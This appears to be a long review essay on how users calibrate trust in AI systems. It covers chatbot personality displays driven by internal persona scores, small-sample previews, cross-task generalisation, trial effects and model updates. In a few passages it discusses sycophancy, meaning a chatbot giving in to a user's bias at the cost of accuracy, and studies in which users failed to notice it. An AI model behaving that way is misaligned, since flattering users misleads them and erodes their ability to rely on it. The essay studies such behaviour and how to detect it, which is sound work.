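In the first session, before anyone had seen a chart, chatting with the chatbot made people's ratings less accurate.

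| Ratings and scores compared | Error, assistant | Error, role-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the chat, initial score | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After the chat, initial score | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat, average score | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After the chat, last score | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Comparing the later ratings with the initial score is a little unfair, because the score may have changed during the conversation people were rating. But the later ratings were also further from the average and last scores than the predictions had been from the initial score. Karny and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI system whose workings are hidden can give people misleading intuitions about it.

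The errors are so large that they also raise doubts about the scores. Someone who moved all six sliders at random would have an error of about 0.58 if every score were zero, and slightly more if the scores varied. Participants did about as badly, even though they had read the chatbot's instructions and talked to it for ten minutes. They placed the chatbot on the correct side of zero about 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. People are unlikely to be this bad at telling a respectful chatbot from a toxic one. The scores may measure something other than what people thought they were rating, or their zero points may be wrong, as they may have been in 2025.

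Errors were larger for the role-playing chatbot, which the researchers attribute partly to its volatility. In simulated conversations, its scores changed by an average of 0.25 per message, compared with 0.23 for the assistant. That difference is too small to explain much, and people's predictions for the role-playing chatbot were already worse before they sent it a message. The researchers also mention its looser instructions, which are a more likely cause.

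### What the two displays added

In the second session, people who saw either display had smaller errors than people who saw neither. The table gives the differences as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Negative values mean smaller errors.

| Ratings and scores compared | Either display, compared with none | Updated display, compared with single chart |
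| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the chat, initial score | −0.49 | not significant |
| After the chat, initial score | −0.34 | not significant |
| After the chat, last score | −0.35 | not significant |
| After the chat, average score | −0.36 | −0.32 |

Karny and colleagues credit both displays with an improvement in their abstract, but they pool the two in their main test. They report no separate test of the single chart against no chart, which is the comparison that matters most for previews.

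Their figures allow a rough estimate of each display's effect. For ratings of the whole conversation, the two displays were on average 0.36 standard deviations better than no display, and the updated display was 0.32 better than the single chart. Compared with no display, the updated display was therefore about 0.52 better and the single chart about 0.20 better. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the single chart's estimate is about 0.30 either way, so the chart may have had no effect on these ratings.

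The single chart did help people predict the chatbot's behaviour before the conversation. At that stage both display groups saw the same kind of chart and had it in front of them while they filled in the form. The researchers then compared their predictions with the numbers behind the chart. The improvement shows that people could read the chart and gave it some weight, as would be expected.

The updated display's advantage over the single chart is also rather fragile. It was significant on only one of four measures (p = .037), and the researchers had not preregistered the study. But they had a good reason to prefer that measure, and the p-value fell to .018 once they adjusted for people's accuracy in the first session. Having a display helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot, where people had the most room to improve.

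### Staying with the first chart

A single chart can mislead through anchoring, the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first figure seen. One participant, P234, stayed anchored to the initial chart, while another, P146, noticed that it was out of date.

The initial chart can be out of date after one message. In simulated conversations, a message written to draw out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by an average of 0.66, a third of the scale. If a user started talking about a bereavement, the chart could become badly wrong, and anyone who still believed it would miss the change.

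P146 was only somewhat better placed than P234. Knowing that a chart is out of date is a reason to stop using it, but the user still has to work out what the chatbot is like now. The drivers in Chemnitz could replace a faulty description with what they saw the cruise control do, but someone without an updated display sees the chatbot's replies and not its current score. Experience therefore does little to help them estimate that score.

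People with the updated display reported looking at it more often than people with the single chart did (d = 0.68) and referring to it more when they rated the chatbot (d = 0.46), but they found it somewhat less clear (d = −0.32). Because the updated display combined a fresh chart, a history and alerts, the experiment cannot show which of these helped. A plain notice that the chatbot's behaviour had changed might have produced part of the effect by stopping people from anchoring on what they saw first.

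### Confidence rose without a chart

Participants also rated how well they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, once before the first session and once after the second. Only the group without a chart became more confident, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = .046). Trust also rose in that group, by 0.27 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the displays tempered overconfidence.

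That is plausible, because a chart that contradicts your prediction reminds you that you can be wrong. But the researchers report no test of whether the change in confidence differed between the groups. A rise that is barely significant in one group and not significant in the others could easily occur even if the displays made no difference.

The result for trust also fits poorly with the 2025 experiment by Karny and colleagues, in which people who had seen a chart had higher final trust. Neither finding is strong, and together they give little reason to expect such charts to reliably raise or lower trust.

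### A yardstick taken from the display

The most serious problem with the 2026 experiment is that it measured people's accuracy against the same kind of internal score that the displays showed. Following the display therefore tends to lower a person's measured error, even if the score misses what users experience.

Suppose the empathy score stays at −0.2 throughout a conversation in which any reader would call the replies warm. A participant who goes by the replies and gives a rating of +7 is off by 0.9, while one who copies the display has no error on this measure. If the score is wrong, the second participant has overrelied on the display by trusting it over the replies, yet the measure would count this as better calibration.

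The wording of the task makes this more likely. After the chat, participants rated the "activation level" of each trait, which the display showed, so people without a display had to estimate a quantity they had never seen.

A user's experience can differ from the score. Participant P224 found the chatbot's replies kind, but the internal score was negative, so P224 was mistaken by the study's measure.

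Other people might well have agreed with P224. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked independent raters to judge replies to people seeking support online. The raters gave an average empathy score of 4.14 to replies from Llama 3.1-70b, a larger relative of the model in the chatbot experiment, and 3.71 to replies from human writers. All of the 70b model's replies restated the person's situation, and 96% validated their feelings. Replies can read as kind because they follow a familiar formula, so P224's score may have detected something that was not apparent from the wording.

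Karny and colleagues use internal scores because, they argue, a model might give in to a user's bias at the expense of accuracy without any sign of this in its reply. Some evidence suggests that users miss such behaviour. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and 12 of the 24 noticed no difference.

The argument works better for sycophancy than for kindness. A sycophantic answer may be false, and someone can check it against the facts. If every reply in a conversation is kind, it is unclear what would make a score for unkindness accurate, unless it predicts an unkind reply later.

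### Whose behaviour does the score describe?

The score may also partly describe the user. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, tracked how close a model was to its usual assistant character during a conversation that led it to say it was conscious. They repeated the conversation while holding the model near that character during its replies. This changed the readings during the replies but barely changed them during the user's messages. They suggest that while a model is reading a message, the direction measured in its activations represents the user rather than the character the model is playing.

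The chatbot displays used readings from the end of the user's message, so a low empathy score might partly reflect an unfeeling message. But Beckmann and Butlin describe their experiment as preliminary, and they used a different model and trait. The last token before a reply may also behave differently from the rest of the message.

The validation of the chatbot scores is somewhat reassuring. The researchers asked chatbots with different system prompts questions from the same pool, and the scores closely followed the prompts, which could not have happened if the scores described only the user.

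It is still unclear whether the scores match the chatbot's replies. Three human judges, including one of the researchers, rated 60 system prompts but no conversations. Their ratings were off by about one point out of ten from the levels the researchers had requested, which shows that the prompts specified roughly the right amount of each trait.

People's judgements could provide a separate measure of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people using a questionnaire rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32). Its direct questions may have helped them notice sycophancy that half the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* missed. If a person's error were measured against such ratings, following a display would reduce it only when the display was right.

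### Integration or milder ratings

Karny and colleagues answer that judging a whole conversation requires people to combine what they saw in each turn. The updated chart shows the latest turn, but the researchers compared participants' ratings with an average over all turns.

The results give this answer some support. If people had simply copied the latest chart, the updated display should have had its clearest advantage when the researchers used the last score, but its only significant advantage was on the average. Still, combining 15 readings from a faulty instrument does not correct them, so the objection about the yardstick remains. The answer also does not apply to the predictions made before the chat, when the chart showed the relevant scores directly.

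Another result also suggests that people did not copy the displays outright. A chart shows which of two opposite traits applies, so copying it should have made people better at placing the chatbot on the correct side of zero. The groups did not differ on this (p = .67).

The displays reduced error without improving people's sense of direction, possibly because they led people to give milder ratings. If the invented participant in the earlier table halved all six ratings, the error would fall from 0.60 to 0.26, although the honesty rating would still be on the wrong side of zero. Leaving every slider at zero would reduce the error to 0.17.

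The researchers scaled the scores against the most extreme ones they could produce in simulated conversations, so ordinary conversations probably gave fairly small scores. People who saw short wedges on the chart may have learned that ratings of 8 or 9 were usually too high. This would improve their calibration to the scale, but it resembles general caution more than discrimination, because they would be no better at telling which traits the chatbot had.

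Milder ratings do not easily explain why the updated display beat the single chart, unless repeatedly seeing short wedges made people's ratings milder still. Correlating each participant's six ratings with the six scores could test this. Halving all the ratings would leave that correlation unchanged, so a higher correlation in the display groups would be evidence that participants had learned something about the particular chatbot.

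### No reliance decision

Like the 2025 experiment, this one did not measure reliance decisions. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, and the researchers staged no errors.

A change in people's trust ratings does not show that their reliance has changed. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that helps people check a language model's claims about research papers against the evidence. The interface lowered participants' trust in the model (d = 0.44) but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The experiment had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in reliance.

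An older experiment on fixed and updated information measured behaviour. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

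Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Stalls can be counted without reference to the aid's confidence, so they measure performance independently of the display.

The two groups of pilots received different information, and at different times. Only the updated readings applied to a particular piece of advice, so the benefit may have come from having information about the case at hand. A chatbot display that updates a general personality profile would not necessarily provide that information.

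## Why what people see in advance transfers poorly to later use

A chart of a chatbot's personality can go out of date during a single conversation. Even if the system never changes, a preview can mislead people because they see a few cases and then rely on the system for others. A truthful preview therefore helps only if users draw the right conclusions from it and the later cases resemble those it showed.

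### Five examples or 29

Suppose a system errs on 10% of cases, and the errors are independent. The chance that five examples contain no error is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so more than half of the people who try five cases will see no errors. A user needs 29 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Error rate | Chance of no error in five examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
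| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, so it grows as systems improve. Few users would sit through 299 examples. Drivers who forgot accurate warnings about rare limitations had the same problem.

Five correct answers rule out a terrible system, since one that was wrong 45% of the time would get all five right only about 5% of the time. But they barely distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%. People who see an error can also misjudge the error rate. If the true rate is 10%, about 33% of users see exactly one error in five examples, which suggests a rate of 20%, and another 8% see two or more.

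Real errors often come in clusters, which makes small samples even less reliable. For example, a transcription program might fail only on one accent, which 10% of speakers have. Someone who tests it on recordings of a single speaker has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, however many recordings they use. Testing it on 29 different speakers would probably reveal a failure, but the tester may not realise that the accent caused it.

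### Examples that somebody chose

These calculations apply to random examples, but developers usually choose what goes into a demonstration. A system that is wrong 60% of the time will still give at least five right answers in 20 attempts about 95% of the time. A developer could show only five real successes, and viewers would learn that the system can do the task but not how often it succeeds. Telling them that the five came from 20 attempts would correct much of the false impression.

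Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google test of how reliably AI models answer easy questions, began with a collection of widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes. The researchers then wrote new questions for which a failure would have "shock value". This suits a test meant to find weaknesses, but someone whose idea of AI came from such posts would expect too many mistakes on ordinary questions.

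Deliberately chosen examples do not always mislead. The lessons in the traffic-light experiment used selected photographs but also gave the AI's accuracy on each type.

### Right once and right every time

An example shows what a system did on one occasion. Kelly and colleagues measured how well one answer predicts the system's next answer to the same question, or to a very similar one. One of their 544 questions is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

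The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants. Random errors alone can produce a drop of about this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time.

Each of 12 representative models got at least one right answer in four attempts on at least 98.5% of the families, but the share of families on which they were consistently right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A demonstration with one right answer could therefore look the same for the best model and the worst.

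These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because at least one model had already got each original question wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who tried a model only on text before giving it photographs would have seen little of its main weakness.

### From one answer to other questions

After seeing an AI handle one question, people also draw conclusions about how it will handle quite different ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

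Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, built a framework for studying how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict its performance on another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

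For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained software to find pairs where it would. According to the software's predictions, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

People also considered how difficult a question seemed. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to make them doubt the model. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, because someone who knows chemistry will rarely get colours wrong. It works less well for language models, which can answer hard questions correctly even when they fail easy ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers can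 make a similar mistake by expecting a model that resembles people on one task to generalise as people do.

Seeing a model answer one question could mislead people even about a very similar one. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

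Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can therefore do worse in use. They imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who relies on the first model only for arithmetic gets 100 right answers and no errors. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics gets 200 right answers and 100 errors. The second model has a higher error rate, but whether its user is worse off depends on how much harm the errors do.

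The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's performance. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted heavily, as they would for someone who uses a model only if they are 99% sure it will answer correctly.

This reversal is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. With the heavy weighting, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, and they were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and software estimates of people's beliefs. Scores in that range mean that, when a model got a question wrong, people had given it roughly a 60% chance of getting it right, whichever model it was. The problem seems to have been that one answer did little to warn people about any model's failures, more than that GPT-4 was especially misleading. The models are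 also old, and current ones fail on different questions.

### From one task to the next

In a later study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked the beliefs of 240 American adults over many answers from a simulated assistant. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time for checking grammar, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures.

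Participants did ten rounds of each task, in one of six orders. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. After that, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants carried part of their opinion of the AI into the next task. Those who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of how often the AI was right started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher in the main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one.

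Part of this link could reflect temperament, because some people expect more of machines whatever the task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. The main analysis allowed for lasting differences between people, but it had little data for this because each participant changed task only twice.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. When the researchers left participants' final beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted their initial beliefs about the next one. Temperament cannot explain this, because participants did not choose which task came first.

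Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks and its success at one could reasonably count as some evidence about another. This inference was misleading in the experiment, where the task with 90% accuracy was followed by one with 30% or 60%, and the task with 30% accuracy by one with 60% or 90%. In a real product, an assistant that is good at one task may more often be good at another.

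The result is still a problem for previews of assistants that do many things. Biswas and colleagues suggest representative demonstrations and warm-up examples for particular tasks. But if a warm-up on picture questions also raises users' expectations about grammar, a developer may need a separate warm-up for each task, and users may have to repeat one whenever they switch tasks.

Participants who expected more of the AI were more likely to let it answer, so a mistaken expectation could affect reliance. However, the main analyses did not separate questions the AI got right from those it got wrong, so they do not give a rate of overreliance.

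Better beliefs about accuracy do not always change how people use advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), giving people information about an AI's accuracy improved some of their beliefs about it, but they moved towards its recommendations about as much as people who did not receive the information.

### How much ten answers can teach

Biswas and colleagues also compared participants with an ideal learner, who combines a starting belief with the evidence as follows:

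new belief = (S × starting belief + right answers seen) / (S + all answers seen)

Here S measures how firmly the person holds the starting belief, as a number of imaginary past answers. The researchers estimated S by asking participants what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer.

Suppose someone starts the grammar task expecting the AI to be 70% accurate, with an S of 10, and then sees it get 3 out of 10 answers right. Their new estimate is (7 + 3) / 20, or 50%. Even this ideal learner, who is shown the correct answer every time, still overestimates the AI by 20 points after ten rounds.

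On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction at only about half the ideal rate. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that participants did not change their estimate at all after 67.3% of the answers. When they did change it, they moved at about 95% of the ideal rate.

People may have learned something even when they left their estimates unchanged, as they did after two answers in three. Late in a task, the ideal change after one answer might be only 2 or 3 points, and many people would not bother to adjust a slider by that much. The people in Vafa and colleagues' survey whose estimates stayed the same may also have learned something. The 95% figure counts only the occasions on which people changed their estimates, so it does not show that they are nearly ideal learners.

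Participants were more likely to change their estimates when the AI's result differed more from what they expected. A surprising failure during a short preview may therefore change people's stated beliefs, while a series of expected successes leaves them unchanged.

### Whether a trial calibrates or recruits

In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues tested whether trying an AI chatbot teaches people when it is worth using. The tasks were short, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist.

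People expected the chatbot to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt often took longer than dealing with the response, and for a sum like 27 + 56, it could easily take longer than working out the answer.

In another experiment with 592 people, the researchers randomly assigned some to do two tasks with the chatbot and others to do two tasks alone. A third group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

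People who had already used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone used it about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the gap arose because the trial made people more likely to use the chatbot, not because working alone put them off.

Trying the chatbot also made participants' view of it slightly less accurate. Participants generally agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but those who had tried the chatbot agreed about a third of a point less on a seven-point scale.

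In the chatbot group, some people had tried the chatbot on easy tasks, where it tends to waste time, and others on harder ones, where it is more useful. If trying it had taught people when to use it, those who had tried it on easy tasks should have used it less afterwards. They used it slightly more, although the difference was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that a trial shows people how a task goes with the system but not how it would have gone without it. Someone who uses a chatbot to add two numbers, for example, does not find out how long the sum would have taken without it. The Berlin operators did learn from practice, but an experimenter told them how they had done.

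Yu and colleagues acknowledge that inertia is another possible explanation. One participant reported using the chatbot for the last two tasks because they were already using it. The researchers measured people's choices immediately after the trial, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

On this evidence, a short trial makes people more likely to use a chatbot without teaching them when it helps, at least on easy tasks. The evidence does not show that a trial makes people accept more errors. The researchers counted anyone who sent the chatbot a prompt as having used it, including people who only wanted to check their own answers. Unnecessary use also wasted a few seconds rather than causing a wrong decision. But a company that judged its trial by how many people used the product afterwards would see the rise to 44.5% as a success.

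### When the model changes

A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while users keep what they learned about the old one. Statements about models' limits can also become outdated. For example, the website of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions for language models, used to say that people's score of 83.7%, from a sample of nine, was higher than every tested model's, including Claude Fable's 81.9%. The site has since crossed out that claim, but someone who read it earlier may still believe it.

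A list of an AI system's failures can go out of date within months. Kelly and colleagues selected their original questions in May and June 2026, keeping those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. By November, the best models were answering 96% to 98% of the finished test correctly on a single try. Some of the five models may already have answered many of the questions reliably, so this is not an exact measure of progress. But a user who had learned in June to distrust AI on such questions would have been rejecting mostly right answers from the best models by November.

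An outdated warning can do considerable harm. Suppose a lesson teaches users to reject an AI's yes-or-no answers on a topic where it is right 40% of the time. Users who reject 100 of these answers make 60 correct decisions. If an update raises the AI's accuracy on the topic to 90%, rejecting 100 answers leads to only 10 correct decisions, and the lesson now causes underreliance. An update that introduces a new weakness causes overreliance, because users go on accepting answers that they should now check.

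Users correct such beliefs slowly through experience if nobody announces the update. A user might see 100 answers from the old version, 60 of them right, and then 20 from the new version, 19 of them right. If they count all the answers equally, they will put the accuracy at 79 out of 120, or 66%, when the recent answers suggest 95%. A notice that the model has changed would give them a reason to discount the older evidence.

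Some previews are easier to update than others. A developer can rewrite a description quickly. Software can recompute a prediction, although Karny and colleagues had to make new persona vectors when they switched to a larger model. Practice with staged failures is much harder to repeat, because someone has to find the new version's failures and every user has to make time for another session.
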